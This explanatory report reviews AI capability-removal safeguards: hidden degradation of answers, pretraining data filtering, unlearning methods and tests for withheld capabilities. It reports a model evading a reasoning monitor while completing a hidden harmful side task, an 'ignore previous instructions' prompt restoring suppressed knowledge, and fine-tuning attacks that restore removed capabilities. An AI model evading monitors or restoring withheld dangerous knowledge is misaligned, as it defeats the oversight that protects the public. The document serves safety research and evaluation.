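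OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex requests in February 2026 came close to an unlabelled fallback, because most of its products did not yet show a notice. An unlabelled fallback misleads the user about which model answered, but the answer is still a real attempt by a working model whose abilities people can measure. Hidden degradation offers no such baseline. Its cause is even harder to identify because quality can also drop for unrelated reasons, such as a provider cutting costs.

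Anthropic's own estimates suggest how differently the policy affected different users. If 0.03% of traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount each, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of their answers. The real share was probably lower, because organisations that develop AI are likely to be heavy users. Suppose, as in the Lisp example, that an ordinary answer is bad 10% of the time and a weakened one 45% of the time. For a user who faces the average risk of 0.03%, only about one bad answer in 700 would come from the safeguard. For someone whose requests trigger it 30% of the time, the probability that a bad answer was a weakened one is

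0.3 × 0.45 / (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10) ≈ 66%

Most people who worried about the safeguard were therefore probably wrong to blame it for a particular bad answer, while a few would have been right most of the time. Neither group had a good way to tell which one they were in. For this reason, Mowshowitz argues that a visible fallback on 0.3% of requests would do less damage than hidden degradation on 0.03%, if the hidden degradation makes users suspicious of 3% of requests.

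Someone who relies on a weakened answer can lose much more than the price of the request. A researcher might ask Fable to program a new training method, run the code for a week and get poor results. If the safeguard caused them, the researcher has wasted the week and may also abandon a method that works or publish evidence against it. With a refusal, the researcher would have lost only the time it takes to find another tool. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* quotes a Reddit user who considered a refusal fair enough but compared the hidden version to "poisoning your code base". Anthropic had described less effective help, not planted errors, but the difference is small for code that has to work, because a less effective programmer makes more errors.

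Mowshowitz points out that every AI company already trains its models to suppress some kinds of output, without telling users each time. But a trained limit usually applies to everyone who sends the same request, so outside testers can find and measure it. A safeguard that switches on only for selected traffic can reduce the model's performance for some customers without affecting its test results.

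Anthropic published the policy but did not tell users when it was applied. Some commenters wondered why the company had disclosed the safeguard at all, since it would have been hard to detect. Another suggested that Anthropic's own researchers would have objected to complete secrecy, and that a leak would have hurt the company far more than disclosure. Disclosure let users avoid Fable and let critics oppose the policy, which is why it changed so quickly. But users still could not tell whether the safeguard had affected a particular answer, so even people it never affected came to doubt the answers they got.

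A provider could reduce that problem by notifying affected customers a few days later. Attackers would lose the immediate feedback that makes a visible safeguard easy to probe, and customers flagged by mistake could redo their work. But even a week's delay would be too long for a researcher who had already started an expensive training run with the weakened code.

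## Filtering the training data so the capability never forms

In data filtering, the developer removes a subject from the training data so that the model never learns it and someone who gets past every other safeguard finds little to use. Refusal training, classifiers and hidden degradation, by contrast, restrict a model that already has the capability.

### From web text to a filtered corpus

The developer first defines the unwanted subject, usually with example documents that belong to it and similar ones that don't. A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to run through a large model at reasonable cost. The developer therefore runs a cheap filter on the whole corpus and a better classifier only on the documents the filter flags. The developer then removes the documents the classifier also flags and trains a model from scratch on the rest.

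A provider that wanted a model that doesn't know Lisp might start by searching the training data for words such as "Lisp" and "defun", a Lisp command. The search would also flag a speech therapy page about lisps, which the classifier should put back. A long discussion of text editors with ten lines of Lisp in the middle is harder to classify. Keeping it would teach the model a little Lisp, but dropping it would also remove the rest of the discussion from the training data. Neither mistake is easy to fix after training.

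EleutherAI built such a pipeline for *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. A language model compiled about 6,000 terms from papers on biology related to weapons. Documents with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the corpus, could then go to a small classifier trained on some 198,000 labelled examples. Filtering took about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the word list had 98% recall and 44% precision, so it caught nearly all the relevant test documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless.

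### What a filtered model still knows

EleutherAI trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data. The "strong" filter dropped every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of the higher-quality text used at the end of training. The "weak" filter treated the main corpus the same way, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, so it dropped only 4.96% of that text.

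The biology test, WMDP-Bio, covers knowledge that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. Because models can often guess the right answer from its form (always picking the longest answer scores 46%), the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

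| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

When each answer was rated separately, filtering reduced the biology score to about chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models still scored about ten points above chance, probably in part because they were still good at guessing. General ability barely declined, although the filter removed a lot of harmless text. But even the unfiltered model had limited biology knowledge, because the researchers stopped training it when it reached 50% on the public version of the test.

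Anthropic's experiment from the same month had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written policy, did best on the test set, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on a whole corpus.

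The researchers also tried a filter that used the small model first and Sonnet second. This should have been the better filter, but the model trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons test than one trained on unfiltered data. They explain that language models wrote the documents used to score the filters, and these may not have resembled real web pages. A developer therefore can't choose a filter by its classification score alone, and has to pretrain a model on the filtered data to check the filter properly.

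With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much filtering would lower the score of a model that would otherwise do well in the subject.

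### Teaching the subject back

Low scores matter little if an attacker who has the weights can easily restore the knowledge. EleutherAI fine-tuned its filtered models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Their scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge. EleutherAI claims "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness" because it expects that fine-tuning on enough good data would overcome any filter.

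In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more as models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored performance on viral proteins in two of their tests. They put the cost of one such run at about $50, and at no more than about $80 even for the largest model.

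The cost of the data may matter more than the cost of computing. Viral protein sequences are available in public databases, but EleutherAI expects good training material to be the bottleneck for weapons-related biology. It notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. If that is right, filtering protects best where the removed material is scarce. It would be a poor way to stop anyone with the weights from training the model to write Lisp, because Lisp code is easy to download.

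### Filtering single tokens

The discussion with ten lines of Lisp in it is a problem only if the provider has to keep or drop whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label each token instead. In their simpler variant, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but gets no training in predicting them:

L = − Σ mₜ · log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

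L is the loss that training reduces, xₜ is the token at position *t*, and mₜ is 0 for unwanted tokens and 1 for all others. In the stricter variant, called removal, a placeholder also replaces each unwanted token, so the model never sees it.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering out individual tokens preserved more biology ability than filtering out whole documents. The effect of token filtering also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size trained, an unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as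 a type of bacteria.

Data filtering might make refusal training harder, since a model that knows nothing about a subject may not recognise it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

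They think token removal works because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why they found that filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A provider could train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another.

Token removal also held up better under fine-tuning. Restoring the 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. EleutherAI reports a much larger advantage for document filtering, more than tenfold over post-training safeguards. The two studies used different models, subjects and attacks, so the size of the advantage is still uncertain.

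### Learning a subject in parameters that can be deleted

All these filters depend on correct labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a low threshold, which also discards more of the harmless text. Larger models can still learn much of the harmless material from the remaining text, but the strictest filters reduced general performance.

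Shilov and colleagues avoid discarding the text at all. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treats the training text in three ways:

- For text labelled as unwanted, training updates only the reserved parameters.
- For text labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
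- For text with no confident label, training proceeds normally and can update everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved parameters specialise in the subject during training, so even unlabelled text about it mostly updates them.

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With an ordinary filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

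The second experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, in which biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The method removed more biology than ordinary filtering at any given level of general performance, but needed 5 or 6% more compute than normal training. The model took 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

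The removable modules of Roland and colleagues build on this work and show a similar tolerance for missing labels in an 800-million-parameter model. With half the training data unlabelled, the model's compute ratio on excluded subjects (lower is better) was 0.60 with the modules off, compared with 0.85 for a filtered model. When all the data is labelled, filtering remains the benchmark for other methods.

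It isn't clear whether label errors matter more or less in the largest models. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in several of these experiments, but none tested a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might pick up a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data.

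### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so EleutherAI's filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when given the abstract of the biology paper each question was based on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the 1,000 questions to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it.

This was close to a test of reading comprehension, a skill the filter was meant to leave intact. Real tasks are harder because someone has to find the right paper first, and often combine several. A person who can find the paper could also read it without a model's help. But many deployed models now search the web themselves, so a filter protects less than the scores without the abstract suggest. When OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology, it concentrated on training the model to use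 a web browser. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that browsing had substantially raised scores on biological risk tests in earlier work.

Other safeguards can cover part of this gap. EleutherAI combined filtering with circuit breaking, which trains the model further so that its activations are scrambled when the subject comes up. Models with both defences resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt, but an attacker who also fine-tuned them could get past both. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives a classifier more text to check. The classifier helps only when the provider runs the model.

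### Skills that no single subject teaches

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, and less well on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving, and EleutherAI suspects this is because being rude or compliant takes no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

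The ability to find software flaws is difficult to filter out because it depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that understands how a program manages memory can often work out where it will fail, even if it has never read an article on hacking. Removing such articles would take away known techniques and terminology, but a developer can't remove the underlying skill without making the model worse at programming. Roland and colleagues filtered out cybersecurity papers, but they measured how well the model predicted similar papers, not whether it could find flaws in real code.

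Developers also continue to improve models' general programming skill after pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model on competitive programming problems, which raised the share it reliably solved from roughly 10% to roughly 70%. Such training probably makes a model better at finding security flaws, even if a filter has removed every article on hacking.

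Harmless and harmful knowledge are also harder to separate in cybersecurity than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks hazardous text during training instead of deleting it. The cybersecurity version had to include harmless security documents that the biology version didn't need, because without them the model tended to refuse harmless requests.

### Legitimate users and the second model

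Filtering denies the capability to everyone, including vaccine researchers and doctors. Chen and colleagues also found that overly aggressive filtering for weapons material mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch, but a developer that had filtered too broadly would have to train the model further or start again.

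To give vetted users the capability, the provider needs a version of the model that has it. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered model to the public and training a copy of it on the removed material for trusted users. This should cost the developer much less than a second full training run. Selective gradient masking produces both versions in one run, since the developer can keep a copy of the model from before it deletes the capability.

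If a provider keeps an unrestricted copy of the model for vetted users, a thief could take it, so the provider loses much of filtering's protection against theft. A developer that publishes its weights and keeps no unrestricted version retains that protection, but it can't offer vetted users the filtered capability.

### Which deployed models are filtered

Several developers report filtering, mostly in general terms. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes using safety classifiers to remove material on CBRN weapons, among other subjects. OpenAI considered filtering an additional layer of defence and thought most of the effective measures came after pretraining, because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports removing some CBRN data. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports "considerable safety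 filtering" for this family of open-weight models, with the stated aim of making harmful output less likely.

OpenAI published more about gpt-oss than most developers do about their models. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, they trained gpt-oss not to refuse and did the same with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but had kept the full datasets. The two models had similar biology scores, so halving the data apparently made no substantial difference. This is weak evidence against filtering, because half of a large biology collection still leaves plenty to learn from. But a report of "reduced" biology data shouldn't reassure anyone unless the model's knowledge has been tested.

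Developers of specialised biology models tend to name the data they removed. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans, other animals and plants). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed a large set of viral proteins and reported that the model was substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in such proteins as a result.

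EleutherAI wrote in 2025 that no provider of general language models had described its filtering method, how much data it removed or precisely how filtering changed the model's capabilities. It attributed this to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, since a full account of a filter would also reveal what was in the training data.

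## Removing a capability after training

A developer has to filter its data before pretraining, but it may discover an unwanted capability only when it tests the finished model. In unlearning, the developer trains that model a little further so that it gets worse at one subject and stays about as good at everything else. This costs far less than training a new model, and the test scores can look just as good. But the usual methods mostly hide knowledge, and the ones that come closer to removing it cost much more.

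### What the training rewards

A provider that wanted its model to unlearn Lisp would collect two sets of text. The forget set would contain Lisp programs and tutorials. The retain set would cover what the model should still be able to do, such as write Python and ordinary prose. The provider would then adjust the weights to minimise

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The second term, weighted by λ, rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. Without the second term, training could meet its objective by ruining the whole model.

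Some methods work on the model's outputs. Gradient difference reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so each step makes the correct next token of a Lisp program less likely. This process has no built-in stopping point. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a small model trained on English and Korean, and the loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to 35. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of only about 12.5. Another method, entropy maximisation, trains the model towards those equal probabilities, and the loss on Korean text ended at 12.4.

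Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's activations instead. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the method along with a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. In the form that later papers describe, its two terms are

L_forget = E ‖M(x_f) − c · u‖²

L_retain = E ‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

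M(x) is the model's activations at a chosen layer when it reads text *x*, and M₀(x) is the same for a frozen copy of the original model. *u* is a random direction, and the number *c* sets its size. When the model reads forget-set text x_f, training pushes its activations towards *cu*, a meaningless pattern that gives the later layers little useful information. On retain-set text x_r, training keeps the activations close to those of the original model.

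An early version of the method, called CUT, used a computed direction instead of a random one. Li and colleagues derived it from the difference between telling the model that it was a novice at a subject and telling it that it was an expert. CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones, where guessing scores 25%. The model's general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

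The damage was less precise than it appears from those averages. The model also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, because the retain set was general Wikipedia text, which did little to preserve it. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

### Why a low score does not show removal

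Li and colleagues had some evidence that unlearning had actually removed the knowledge. Simple probes trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. On two sample questions, an automated attack jailbroke the larger Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500.

These results would also fit a model that still had the knowledge but had learned not to use it. RMU gives some reason to suspect this, because the model has to recognise hazardous text to scramble its activations only on that text. A probe that reads those activations would find nothing, even if the weights still held the facts.

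A multiple-choice score well below chance can suggest that a model still has the knowledge. A model that knows nothing about Lisp should get about a quarter of four-choice Lisp questions right. A model that got only 5% right would have to recognise the correct answers well enough to avoid them. The sensible target for capability removal is therefore the score of a comparable model that never trained on the subject.

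Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for its original meaning, which was making a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a particular set of data. They complain that researchers now also use the word for refusal training, output filters and scrambled activations, and score all of these by whether the model fails to give the expected answer, a measure on which a blanket refusal does very well.

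This objection is strong for privacy and copyright, where someone wants specific data removed. It matters less to a provider that wants to keep people from building weapons, because that provider would accept a model that is worse at the subject than a retrained one. But the provider still needs to know whether the capability will come back, and it can't tell that from the score. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) notes that similar forgetting scores can come from a small local change, almost no change, suppressed behaviour or widespread damage.

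### Recovering facts that a model had supposedly unlearned

One way to check whether unlearning removed information from a model is to retrain it on the forget set and measure how fast its score recovers, but the retraining might teach the material again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by retraining on some of the facts and testing on others.

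They chose facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years in which unrelated events happened. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on 628 and tested it on another 157. Knowing when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain doesn't reveal when Pac-Man came out, so if the model could suddenly date Pac-Man, the date must still have been in its weights. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

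The main experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. This held for historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

The figure slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the original model's margin over guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the historical dates.

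A fourth dataset, made up of invented people and their years of birth, gave a different result after a correction. Deeb and Roger taught the model these facts by fine-tuning, and first reported that retraining recovered them too. Then a reviewer asked about duplicate names, and some people in the dataset turned out to have more than one birthday. Without the duplicates, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so the first two methods had apparently removed almost all of the facts.

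The correction does not affect the other three datasets. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that fine-tune a model on invented facts and then test whether unlearning removes them overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining. They had only one such dataset, so it is unclear how general this is.

They also tested whether their method could detect knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, which left the original knowledge in place. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35% before retraining and 83% after.

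The test works less well for skills. Retraining a model on half of Lisp would also teach it much of the other half, so good performance on the second half would be weak evidence that the model had kept the skill. For facts, a failure to recover them doesn't prove they were removed, because a removal method might hide each fact in a different way.

### Training a new network to imitate the unlearned one

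Lee and colleagues showed that a model can retain part of a capability even when it behaves almost identically to a model that never had it. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle.

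A network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Perfect imitation therefore produced this slow learning only in a network that had never known Korean.

This suggests a way to make unlearning last. The developer first makes the model unlearn the subject by an ordinary method, then distils that model into a fresh student network. The student can't learn Lisp from a teacher that produces noise whenever Lisp comes up, even if the teacher's weights still contain that knowledge.

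Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, entropy maximisation and RMU. They tested it on removing Korean and, in a 300-million-parameter model, on removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The students relearned the forgotten subject much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. RMU did worst on arithmetic, probably because its teacher was already poor. That teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% after entropy maximisation.

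Training a student from scratch costs about as much as another pretraining run. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

θ stands for the weights, *N* for random weights and β for their scale. If α is 0, the model stays as it was, and if α and β are both 1, the result is a fresh random network. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the retained skills, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

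More damage made relearning slower but increased the compute needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as perfect data filtering and used 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining from scratch. The attack was demanding for models this small. It used up to 500 steps of retraining (about 8 million tokens of Korean), and Lee and colleagues took the best result from ten learning rates.

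That saving doesn't account for the cost of training the original model. A developer that knew from the start that it wanted a model without Lisp would spend less by filtering the training data and training once. UNDO makes more sense when the model already exists. Full distillation also suits developers that already plan to distil a cheaper model, as many do, because they can add an unlearning step first at little extra cost.

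The method did less well on a real pretrained model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. UNDO again made the WMDP knowledge harder to relearn, but the model scored 4.88% lower on general knowledge on average, and the overall trade-off was not clearly better than that of rival methods. Lee and colleagues had to keep the damage mild because with α at 0.6, the value used in the Korean and arithmetic comparison, Gemma's general knowledge score fell from 55% to 25%, the level of guessing, and did not recover.

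They blame the small amount of repair training, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had trained Gemma on. This is plausible, since the smaller models had needed 20% to 35% of their original data to recover from the same damage. The same share for Gemma would be at least 400 billion tokens, so testing this explanation would take a much larger budget.

*DUET* (2026) used distillation to train a prompt-based restriction into a student model's weights. The teacher was an ordinary model with an added instruction not to reveal what it knew about Harry Potter. Telling the teacher to ignore previous instructions raised its score on Harry Potter questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the unrestricted model's 40, but the same prompt raised the student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. This shows that the student resists one simple kind of prompt, a much easier test than retraining.

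### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Several methods from 2026 try to make unlearning harder to reverse. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), ordinary methods mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's activations, and retraining easily changes them back. The paper's method also changes minor patterns, and those changes largely survive retraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes another approach, which trains the model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the unlearning. In their comparison, Lee and colleagues found that this approach held up poorly against longer retraining.

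*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) makes a model forget everything outside a chosen subject, the reverse of usual unlearning. Jailbreaks then almost never worked, while harmful and jailbreak prompts typically succeeded 5% to 10% of the time against models trained to refuse. The method could suit a single-purpose assistant, but it would remove too much knowledge for a general one to be useful.

The largest gain came from starting earlier, during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a pretraining corpus, as Rathi and Radford had done. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives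 the results for their largest models, which have about a billion parameters.

| Method | Retraining needed to catch up | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens | 20× |

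The advantage over document filtering was threefold in the smallest model and greater in larger ones. General performance hardly changed, though biology performance fell somewhat. Suppression increased the training needed to learn medicine, but anyone with the weights could still do it with little data, since 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, or roughly the text of a few hundred research papers. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models had lost their advantage over token filtering by the end of a longer attack.

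One side experiment shows how misleading the score before retraining can be. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages of past steps. In the smallest model, the loss on medical text rose about 23 times as much when ordinary and suppression steps shared these averages as when each had its own. Nearly all of that extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

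### Slow relearning and missing information

Most of these studies treat slow relearning as a sign that information is missing. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that one can occur without the other. Different sets of weights can give exactly the same outputs but respond differently to further training, so a developer could slow down relearning without removing any information. They also construct a simple model that contains no information about the forbidden answers but learns them in one step.

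The argument applies to filtering as well as unlearning, and the paper tests it on EleutherAI's filtered and unfiltered models. After an adjustment that takes little compute and doesn't change its outputs, the filtered model reached 69.3% on the questions used for retraining, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. When the unfiltered model was adjusted instead, it relearned more slowly than the filtered one. The paper concludes that filtering may do little or nothing to resist retraining.

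Their own results on new questions support a weaker conclusion. The filtered model scored 45.3% on these questions without the adjustment and 54.0% with it, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. The adjustment therefore closed a little over half the gap, and the rest may reflect knowledge that the filtered model lacked. The size of that remainder is uncertain because each model had only three runs, with margins of two to five points. The retraining also lasted only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in EleutherAI's own test.

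Even so, the criticism weakens any claim based only on relearning speed. Glarou and Jaggi gave their attacker the best learning rate and schedule they could find, but they acknowledge that they did not try every kind of modification, so part of their twentyfold advantage might disappear in the same way.

### Unlearning or filtering

| | Data filtering | Unlearning by fine-tuning | Unlearning, then distillation |
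|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | A classifier labels the whole corpus | Small forget and retain sets | Small forget and retain sets |
| Cost | Little if the developer was about to train anyway, otherwise a new training run | A short fine-tuning run | 60% to 80% of a new run to match filtering in small models |
| Correcting a mistake | More training, or a new run | Start again from a saved copy | Redo the unlearning, then repeat the distillation |
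| Resistance to retraining | Usually better, but disputed | Poor for knowledge from pretraining | Close to filtering in small models, unproven in large ones |

Lee and colleagues stress that unlearning needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering needs them for all of it. The practical difference is smaller, because a classifier that takes little compute, like EleutherAI's, can do most of the labelling. Unlearning mainly saves the developer from having to decide before training what to remove.

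Mistakes are clearly easier to correct with unlearning than with filtering. A developer that found its model had lost basic virology knowledge could go back to the saved original and try a milder setting the same day. With filtering, it might not discover the problem until the end of a pretraining run. But the saved original is as vulnerable to theft as any other unrestricted copy.

Filtering is more durable than removing a capability after training, and its advantage may grow with model size. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, RMU's resistance to retraining fell faster than filtering's. Before retraining, their RMU models were much worse than the filtered ones at predicting medical text, but the gap shrank almost as soon as retraining began.

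Ordinary unlearning might be enough for a provider that keeps its model's weights private, because outsiders usually can't retrain the model. Li and colleagues had this case in mind, with only approved users getting access to the original model. But prompts can also recover supposedly unlearned knowledge. Yoon and colleagues cite studies that recovered it by paraphrasing questions or asking in several languages, and others in which compressing the model's weights was enough to expose it.

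It is unclear whether any leading provider uses unlearning in a deployed model. Rathi and Radford cite developers' own reports of data filtering, but only research on unlearning. This is weak evidence that providers avoid unlearning, because a company could add an unlearning step before distilling a model without disclosing it.

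## Testing whether a capability is absent or withheld

One working Lisp program proves that a model can write Lisp, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't, because the testers may not have managed to bring the ability out. Testing for a missing capability therefore means ruling out other reasons for the failures. The tests that rule out the most reasons also require the most access to the model, so most outsiders can run only the weaker ones.

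| Test | What a continued failure rules out | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated and reworded prompts | Bad luck or an unclear request | Any user |
| Better tools and more attempts | Too little time, or no way to run and check the work | Anyone with programming access and a budget |
| A helpful-only model | Ordinary refusals | The developer and testers it invites |
| Brief fine-tuning | A skill that a few examples would release | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
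| Comparison with a model never trained on the subject | Leftover knowledge that speeds up relearning | Whoever can afford to train the second model |

### Prompts, attempts and tools

The Firefox exploit test described earlier gives an idea of how many repetitions it takes to rule out bad luck. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials, so it has the ability but uses it unreliably. If every trial had the same chance of success, the probability that five trials would all fail is

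(1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 63%

A tester who stopped after five tries would therefore probably conclude that Opus 4.8 could not write such exploits. Ruling out a success rate that high with 95% confidence would take 33 failures in a row. Repeated tries can also expose refusals. The models in Jordan's experiment refused some prompts on some tries but not on others, and one good answer is enough to show that a model has the ability.

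Changing the prompt can reveal more than repeating it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 ordinary tasks, each with a harmful side task, and told it to complete both without alerting a second model that could read its reasoning. Mythos 5 was almost always caught because it kept mentioning the side task in its reasoning. An automated search then found an addition to the prompt that forced the reasoning into a rigid template with no room for such remarks, and the success rate rose to 9.2%. Fine-tuning on successful examples from a similar test raised the success rate less and made the model decline the side task more often. The order of the tests in the table is therefore only a rule of thumb.

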